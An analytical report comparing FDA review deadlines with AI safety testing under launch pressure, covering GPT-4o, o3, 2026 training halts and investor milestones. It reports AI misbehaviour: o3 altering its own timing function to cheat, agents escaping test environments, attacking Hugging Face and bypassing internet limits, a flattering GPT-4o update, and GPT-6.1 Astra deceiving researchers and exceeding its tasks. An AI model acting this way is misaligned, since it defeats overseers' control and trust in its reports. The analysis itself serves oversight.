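If a company submits major new data during the review, the FDA can extend the deadline, usually by three months. Without an extension, reviewers would have to assess the new data in the time left or refuse approval and start another round of review.

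The extra two months serve as reserve time in the schedule, and the meetings should reveal problems before the final weeks. Under the old deadline, a company might learn of a serious objection only when the FDA rejected its application.

The FDA hired Eastern Research Group, a consultancy, to evaluate the new arrangement. The group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016) covers reviews up to June 2016. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described the 2015 interim report as mostly good news for the FDA and the industry. Citeline's *The “Program” At Half-Time* reported that companies considered the better communication well worth the longer review period, although inspections of drug factories remained a problem.

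The interim report also concluded that the programme had made approval in the first round of review more likely, a finding that the industry associations PhRMA and BIO endorsed. A first-round approval saves a company from resubmitting, so a longer first review can still bring a drug to patients sooner. But communication and first-round approvals measure how smoothly reviews run, not whether approvals near the deadline became safer. A regulator that had become more lenient would also approve more drugs in the first round.

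In fiscal year 2025, the FDA still met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals, and according to its preliminary figures, it reviewed 100% of novel drugs on time. Of the applications filed the year before, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review.

In August 2026 the FDA published its proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032, which depend on Congress renewing the fees before they expire in September 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the commitments would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its discretion, so reviewers who are nearly finished could take longer without missing the target. If reviewers routinely used the extension, approvals might bunch before the extended deadline instead.

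## GPT-4o and o3: safety testing compressed before a launch

Testers of an AI model can't meet a deadline by rejecting the model, as FDA reviewers can with a drug. The best-documented cases of a launch date shortening safety tests are OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Newer models have since replaced both, and developers held back some releases in 2026, so these cases are evidence only of how OpenAI worked at the time.

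### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for safety before release. Later that year it set up a preparedness team to test for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the team's new procedure.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry those tests to meet it. Its sources were three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

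A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said one week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful. She added that the company would allow more time in future.

Both the anonymous critics and the company's representative say that testing took one week, before a launch date that was already set, so the evidence for this does not come from the critics alone. They disagree about whether a week was enough.

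The representative also described how the team had prepared for a short test period:

- In April, company leaders agreed to a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
- A few weeks before the launch, the team began practising the tests so that it could start as soon as it had the model.
- It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
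- It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them.

The fallback plan was the most valuable of these measures because it let OpenAI keep its date without committing to the newest version. But it could work only if the team recognised an alarming result within days.

OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The May date therefore applied only to the parts that OpenAI considered ready.

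There is a reasonable case for a short test here. Employees expected the model to pass, and its text abilities were close to those of GPT-4 models that the public had already used for a year. A dangerous surprise was less likely than after a large jump in ability. But a developer can repeat this argument for every small step, until the latest model is far more capable than the last one that anyone tested thoroughly.

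Two former employees criticised OpenAI by name, but their statements are limited evidence about the GPT-4o tests. William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates, but he resigned in February 2024, before the tests. Jan Leike, who co-led another safety team, resigned days after the launch. He criticised the company's priorities in general, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

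### The alleged race with Google

Several lawsuits give a reason for the May date. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that spring, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the release of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports that Google launched a competing Gemini model the next day. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes the parents' claim that the change "made proper safety testing impossible".

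Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the accusation, alleging that Altman personally overruled the safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into one week. The complaint relies partly on an anonymous source's remark to the Washington Post about the launch party, so it is not fully independent of the newspaper's reporting. Internal emails or sworn testimony about who chose the date, and why, would be much stronger evidence.

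The claim about Google is still an allegation, and the wider litigation was growing in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in San Francisco.

Even if Altman did move the date, it would be hard to connect the lost test time to Adam Raine's death. The week of testing that the Washington Post described was for catastrophic risks, whereas the Raines' case concerns how ChatGPT responded to a teenager in distress. The version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in spring 2025 was also different from the one OpenAI had tested in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The plaintiffs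 could reply that a later launch would have left time for other safety tests too, but they would have to show that OpenAI would have run the relevant ones.

### Days or weeks for o3

OpenAI launched o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April 2025. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just days" for evaluations that used to take months. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a reposted news article. They blamed competition for the shorter testing. One person who was testing o3 at the time called the hurry reckless and said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

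The sources compared o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4 and discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A tester with one week would miss anything that takes two months to find. However, two months is not a minimum for every later model, because GPT-4's testers were still working out how to examine such a model, and later teams could start with their methods and warning signs.

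The newspaper's sources also criticised what OpenAI tested. Someone who wants to misuse a model may be able to fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised data such as virology papers. OpenAI had committed to testing models fine-tuned in this way. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that it had done so only for older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping this commitment. These tests need custom data, a training run and outside experts, so they are especially hard to fit into a short schedule.

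A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints" (versions saved before training has finished) and then released a different model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI's main defence was that it needed less time because it had automated many tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain part of the reduction, because software runs thousands of test questions much faster than people do, but it helps less with designing tests or interpreting odd answers. If all of GPT-4's six months (26 weeks) of testing had been necessary, OpenAI would have had to automate at least 96% of the work to finish it in one week through automation alone. Reusing old tests and adding staff would help, but the company would still have had to skip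 some work or show that it was unnecessary.

The phrase "just days" was also inaccurate for at least one tester. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can work on their own, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini before release. OpenAI (2025) says in the models' system card that METR's work lasted 15 days, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* that it lasted three weeks. Both figures would be right if OpenAI counted working days.

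In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR said its evaluation took "a relatively short time". It used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model run code and work through a task in steps. It also had no access to o3's internal reasoning, which it considered important for interpreting the results.

Even in a short test, METR was able to estimate that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, longer than earlier trends had predicted. It also caught o3 cheating on 1–2% of its attempts, for example by changing the function that timed its own program. On one set of research tasks, o3 cheated in seven of 164 attempts. Had METR counted those seven as genuine successes, o3's total score would have been far above that of human experts. Failures this common are likely to appear in a short test, though someone has to read the records closely to recognise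 them. METR could easily have missed much rarer kinds of cheating.

### What evaluators can do in three weeks

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the length of access affects the work of outside testers. It assumes a fixed number of staff, so longer access also means more hours of expert work.

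| Work | Three weeks or less | 20 business days or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying known prompts and attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Running public benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating failed or doubtful tests | Usually not | Yes |
| Adapting old tests and building tools for the model | Usually not | Yes |
| Designing new tests | Usually not | Yes |

A short testing period is therefore good for finding obvious weaknesses and getting a rough idea of what a model can do. The work it leaves out matters because a model often fails a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as misusing a tool, running out of time or misreading the instructions. Testers who cannot fix the problem and try again will record an inability that may not exist. Charnock and colleagues also point out that testers without time to check a result may instead overstate a danger.

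METR spent three engineer-weeks, an amount of work three engineers could do in a week, on getting the best performance out of o1, the model before o3. As a result, o1's score on an early version of METR's main measure more than doubled. If o3 had improved as much, its result would have risen from an hour and a half to more than three hours.

Charnock and colleagues based the comparison in the table on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on measurements, and their two categories are only about a week apart. The main difference is probably whether testers have time to act on their first results, and how much time they need will depend on the model.

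Outside evaluators commonly had little time with models in this period, even where nobody reported a rush. METR received a checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, also had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week may have been what developers were used to offering, which makes it harder to blame a short test on one launch date.

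Longer access also has drawbacks. The developer has to supervise the evaluators and may have to delay the launch. If training continues during those 20 days, the problem with checkpoints returns. The developer can avoid this only by shortening training or postponing the launch.

More information can sometimes make up for a lack of time. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it could use the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how far METR could trust its own results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this a big step forward. The reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's tests of o3 could not have reliably detected deliberate underperformance.

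### What more time might have found

The effect of the missing weeks of testing cannot be measured, because nobody tested either model both quickly and slowly. GPT-4 is a poor comparison, since it was a different model and OpenAI tested it under a different process. METR's work on o1 is more useful because it compares one model before and after extra effort, but it covers only one evaluator and one kind of ability.

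A higher test score matters most when a model is close to the threshold for stronger safeguards. GPT-4o was probably far enough below it that doubling its score might have changed nothing. The case for more testing time is stronger for o3. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected future models to cross the threshold soon. With so small a margin, a few more weeks of testing could have changed o3's classification.

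There is no public evidence that longer testing would have revealed a catastrophic risk in either model. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, and nobody has linked a catastrophe to GPT-4o or o3. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the tests were adequate, since a model without a dangerous ability will do no catastrophic harm however badly its developer tests it. NASA made a similar mistake when it treated the shuttle's safe returns as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

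### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's tests from its system card, but some developers launched models without one. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Mowshowitz noted that it still had no model card (a similar, usually shorter report) when o3 launched with its system card three weeks later. Google published one that April. Google's AI laboratory had signed the White House commitments on testing and transparency.

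The problem extended beyond GPT-4o and o3. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a table comparing how developers tested for dangerous abilities, which has the entry "No tests reported" for some of them.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch. METR's own report on the model is dated 7 August 2024 in its list of *Evaluation reports*.

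A safety report may be late even if the tests were done on time. Writing the report is one of the last tasks before a launch, so a fixed date may reduce the time for writing but not for testing. A company may also publish late because no rule requires it to publish sooner, or because it treats an early release as a trial. Whatever the reason, customers and researchers cannot tell whether testing was careful, hurried or skipped until the report appears, and by then many people may be using the model.

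### An update launched over testers' doubts

In April 2025, nine days after the o3 launch, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually frank explanation.

The update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

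Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it, so the testers had no figures to support their impression. Managers weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

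OpenAI's account does not mention a launch date, a rival's event or a shortage of time. The update was routine and OpenAI had not even planned to announce it prominently, so postponing it by a week would presumably have done little harm. Managers can overrule testers without a hard deadline, and nothing in the public record suggests that one was responsible here, though a company explaining its own mistake might leave out internal pressure to ship.

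OpenAI's managers treated inconclusive evidence as permission to proceed, as managers did the night before the Challenger launch. More time on the same checks would not have helped much, because a longer trial with users who enjoyed the flattery would probably have produced more approval. Time to build a sycophancy test would have been more useful, and OpenAI added such tests to its launch process after the failure.

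OpenAI could also reverse its mistake quickly. It completed the rollout on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do this, but a railway or a drug company would find it much harder. Restoring an earlier version works well for a fault that shows up at once in ordinary conversations. It would be far less useful against a dangerous ability that one user discovers and keeps secret, and it cannot undo bad advice that someone has already followed.

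After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the measurements looked good. Management would still decide whether testers' doubts were serious enough to stop an update. OpenAI also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first.

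## Models held back in 2026: delayed releases and training runs

A developer that sets its own launch date can also change it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed new models and stopped or delayed training, which can hold up later models. The US government asked for one of these delays, and the companies decided on the rest themselves.

| What stopped | From | Reason given | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
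| General release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June | Government concern about cybersecurity | A preview period |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's next models | Late July | A security failure, and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer | The same | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September | Another security failure | 11 days |
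| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November | Higher standards for security and behaviour | At least six weeks |
| General release of new Anthropic models | Autumn | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until the safeguards improve |
| Full internal use of an Anthropic model | 2026 | Unfinished testing and monitoring | While that work continued |

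### A government request in June

On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Trump administration wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, which worried about how the model could be misused. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

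The administration asked for a staged release, so OpenAI could still begin with its partners and lost only the sales to customers who had to wait. The reported reason was a general concern about misuse, so the case is better evidence that a government can slow a launch than that test results can.

The same administration opposed a wider slowdown. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and so would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

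### OpenAI's two halts in training

OpenAI's first halt came after it discovered on 20 July that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had escaped from a test environment and were attacking Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed those jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

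OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, while work for customers continued. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

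OpenAI also said it was slowing down because it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack well enough to reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. According to Fortune, the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face.

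The dates suggest that the attack caused the pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the start of the pause in late July, within days of the discovery, whereas OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. Some evidence about Astra may have arrived earlier. However, the Astra finding better explains why a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold in mid-August, after the two weeks were over. The written commitment may have helped keep them on hold, since a company that has promised to stop at a threshold has less room to argue against stopping. But OpenAI alone judged whether Astra had reached the threshold.

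The new controls failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the affected run and later extended the halt to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

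The halt lasted 11 days from the day of the incident, though the wider part of it was shorter. Instead of setting a restart date, OpenAI required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and then attack its own system to look for others. It said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which is a good reason to allow some spare time in the schedule for any later model.

The September halt covered tests as well as training, because testing a model that can hack is risky. With a fixed launch date, the developer would have lost those days of testing. A developer that stops work for safety reasons therefore has to be willing to delay the launch too, or the halt will leave it knowing less about the model.

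OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Over ten weeks, this extra computing equals two weeks of the same work without monitoring. Because the monitoring is permanent, it will soon have used more computing than was lost to the pause, at least in the jobs it covers, unless OpenAI finds a way to monitor with less.

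Neither halt kept OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. Axios reported the Astra delay on 7 August in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and the model launched as GPT-6 Astra within five weeks. The French site Le Recul reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI released another model in the Critical category four days after announcing the September halt.

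### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

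Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". The two are probably connected, because a model that keeps trying when blocked is more useful but also more likely to look for a way around a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI's delay of its latest model is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping a launch. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. They had a stronger case than the testers who doubted the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, because they had seen specific misbehaviour in tests.

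Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to release it. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

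The delay was short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so even if it had meant to launch GPT-6.1 on 1 October, customers waited less than seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. A developer loses much less by skipping an update than by holding back a whole generation of models.

OpenAI may have used those weeks to remove the faults through further training. When the company shelved GPT-6.1, Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. To show that a quick successor is safer, a developer needs results from tests it did not use to fix the model, and new tests take time to design.

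### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the company's delays in his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that companies need to slow AI development enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable.

In the most unusual of the delays, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted to improve its alignment work (getting a model to behave as intended) and the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). He adds that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

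This delay did not directly help pre-deployment evaluation, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. It makes more sense for security, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training has produced something worth stealing. Protection for the weights therefore has to be ready well before launch, while safeguards against misuse by customers are not needed until customers have access.

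Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers, had not reached the standard Amodei thought more capable models needed. Separately, it restricted employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages but treats the six weeks as a delay to a public release, although Amodei applied that figure only to pretraining.

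Restricting internal use has different drawbacks from postponing a launch. Customers see no change, but the company's researchers lose some of the help of its best model, which can slow work on the next one. The restriction also addresses risks that begin before the public launch, which a release gate at launch would miss.

When OpenAI announced its first pause in the summer, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is compatible with Anthropic's November delay if the delay was a precaution for a more capable model. But Anthropic's models had escaped from test environments that summer, so the company had some direct evidence that its controls needed work, even if no single incident caused the delay.

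Outsiders cannot easily verify the six-week delay, because Anthropic had not announced when pretraining would start. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower, and that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for little gain. A dated plan from before the decision, or records of what the computers did in December, would be better evidence. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, which may let them see such records.

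### Why the dates moved

Safety evidence explains the GPT-6.1 Astra delay and OpenAI's September halt well, because in both cases the company named a particular fault and stopped the work it affected. The case is weaker for Anthropic's pretraining delay, where the only evidence is the company's own account of its standards.

Public pressure was strong throughout. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August. In September, former researchers issued warnings that spread widely online, and some employees resigned. Amodei's essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI. One of StanislavKrym's commenters noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress met.

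Pressure and evidence are hard to separate because the same incidents produced both, though the order of events in September helps somewhat. OpenAI stopped the affected training run because of the escape. Condon reports that it announced the much wider halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Pressure may well have influenced how far the halt went, even if it began because of the escape.

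The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra was also conveniently timed. It came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and before Altman's speech at OpenAI's annual developer conference. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported the decision, so OpenAI may not have chosen the day.

None of these launches had a binding external date, so OpenAI and Anthropic could change their plans without breaking a contract, cancelling a ceremony or getting anyone's permission. That freedom made the delays possible but doesn't explain why the companies chose them, since OpenAI was equally free to postpone GPT-4o in 2024 and did not.

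Before 2026, developers had already postponed models that performed badly. In December 2023 Google put off launch events for its first Gemini model because the model didn't reliably handle some non-English questions, according to The Information. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Developers can postpone a release in the same way when testing isn't finished.

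Delaying a model to improve its performance protects future sales, so it is weak evidence of how much a company values safety. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores instructions and misreports its own work is both unsafe and a bad product. A company that cared only about its customers might have held it back too. Anthropic's pause over misuse classifiers is better evidence that a company sacrificed commercial interests for safety, because most customers would never have noticed a weak classifier.

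OpenAI also had a commercial reason to accept a delay in September. Heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left it short of computing power, and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position loses less by withholding another model that many people would want to use, and by pausing training if it can use some of the same machines to serve customers. But the shortage cannot explain the July pause, which began before GPT-6 Astra launched, and the new monitoring makes the shortage worse.

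The test results are probably the main reason GPT-6.1 Astra was held back, though the political climate and the shortage made the decision easier. There is too little evidence on Anthropic's delays to rank the explanations.

### How long six weeks is

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead.

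Those percentages are the largest losses a delay of this length could cause. A six-week delay to pretraining postpones the launch by six weeks only if everything else has to wait for it. If the team would have needed four of those weeks anyway to prepare data or finish other experiments, the launch slips by only two weeks. Extra time spent on security before training may also prevent a longer stoppage later.

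The loss also depends on what rivals do. If two companies both slow down by six weeks, the gap between them stays the same, and only developers who kept going catch up or pull further ahead. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has said that its own pause in training and testing hurt it competitively, and has argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind. This is the main reason both companies want rivals to accept shared limits.

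Critics think the delays are too short to matter. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) warned in August that a temporary pause might not be enough. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and called for regulation with enforceable limits. OpenAI's release schedule partly supports this criticism. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, stricter requirements were slowing its releases, yet it had launched GPT-6 Astra, two more GPT-6 models and GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months.

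The September escape is more direct evidence that OpenAI's first pause was too short, or that the company spent it on the wrong repairs. After two weeks of work on its test environments, an agent still found a way out. NASA did not fly the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. That is not a sensible standard for an AI developer, because software is much quicker to fix than a rocket and nobody died in OpenAI's incidents. But NASA kept the shuttle grounded for as long as it took to redesign and test the booster joint.

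The six-week delay is long enough if Anthropic finishes the security and alignment work in that time. Amodei has said he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Naming a month still creates a new deadline, which the company's researchers, investors and rivals can plan around. If the work runs late, Anthropic will have to either postpone again or start the model with weaker protection than it wanted.

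## Funding, share listings and computing contracts tied to dates

OpenAI and Anthropic could delay models in 2026 because no outside date bound their launches. Their investors and suppliers do set dates, though, and large sums depend on them. An investor milestone is an event or date on which funding, shares or payment depends. No public record shows an AI developer cutting safety tests to reach one. Some contracts are public and show who would lose money if a model came late, but the link to testing is an inference from those incentives.

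### Funding that depends on an event

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI with co-investors. They paid $10 billion in April and planned to pay the rest in December. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if, by the end of the year, OpenAI had not completed a corporate restructuring that would give investors ordinary shares. OpenAI completed it on 28 October, and SoftBank made its remaining payment in December.

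To meet this condition, OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit that controls it. No model test could have affected whether the condition was met. The deadline may have helped safety, because the two officials were negotiating with a company that stood to lose $20 billion. They obtained a commitment that OpenAI's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

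In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, including $35 billion that would follow only when OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported that these included a stock market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work. A payment for reaching a level of ability gives a developer a reason to report high scores, the opposite of the incentive a safety framework creates.

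Anthropic's terms are better known because it published many of its contracts when it applied to list its shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes two offers of further money from companies that also sell computing to Anthropic. The table compares these offers with the OpenAI deals, including a grant of AMD shares described below.

| Money or shares | Condition | Effect of a late model |
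| --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank to OpenAI, up to $20 billion at risk | Restructuring by 31 December 2025 | None |
| Amazon to OpenAI, $35 billion | Reportedly a listing or artificial general intelligence | Possible |
| Google to Anthropic, up to $20 billion | Revenue over the previous 12 months, and terms in other computing contracts | Through lost sales |
| Amazon to Anthropic, up to $15 billion | Computing capacity, in steps of $5 billion | None directly |
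| AMD to OpenAI, up to 160 million shares | Chips deployed, and AMD's share price | None directly |

Google's offer is the clearest case in which a developer could lose its funding by postponing a launch. Even there the pressure looks mild, because a six-week delay changes a 12-month revenue total only slightly and Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets before. Anthropic had drawn none of the money by the end of June. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that outsiders cannot check how close the next target is, because Anthropic blacked out the figures.

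### Shares that vest as chips go in

In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in tranches:

1. The first tranche vests when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips. The companies planned to start that deployment in the second half of 2026.
2. Further tranches vest as OpenAI's purchases grow towards six gigawatts.
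3. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price, with targets that rise to $600 for the final tranche. That is more than three times the price just before the announcement.

OpenAI must also reach technical and commercial milestones, and the warrant expires in October 2030. At $600 a share, the full grant would be worth $96 billion.

The warrant gives OpenAI little reason to hurry a model's tests, because OpenAI can install chips while it holds back a model. It mainly puts pressure on the people who build and commission the data centres. Amazon's offer to Anthropic is similar, since each $5 billion depends on capacity. If these deals lead a developer to hurry a launch, the most likely reason is that it needs revenue to pay for the chips.

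### Computing bills that fall due anyway

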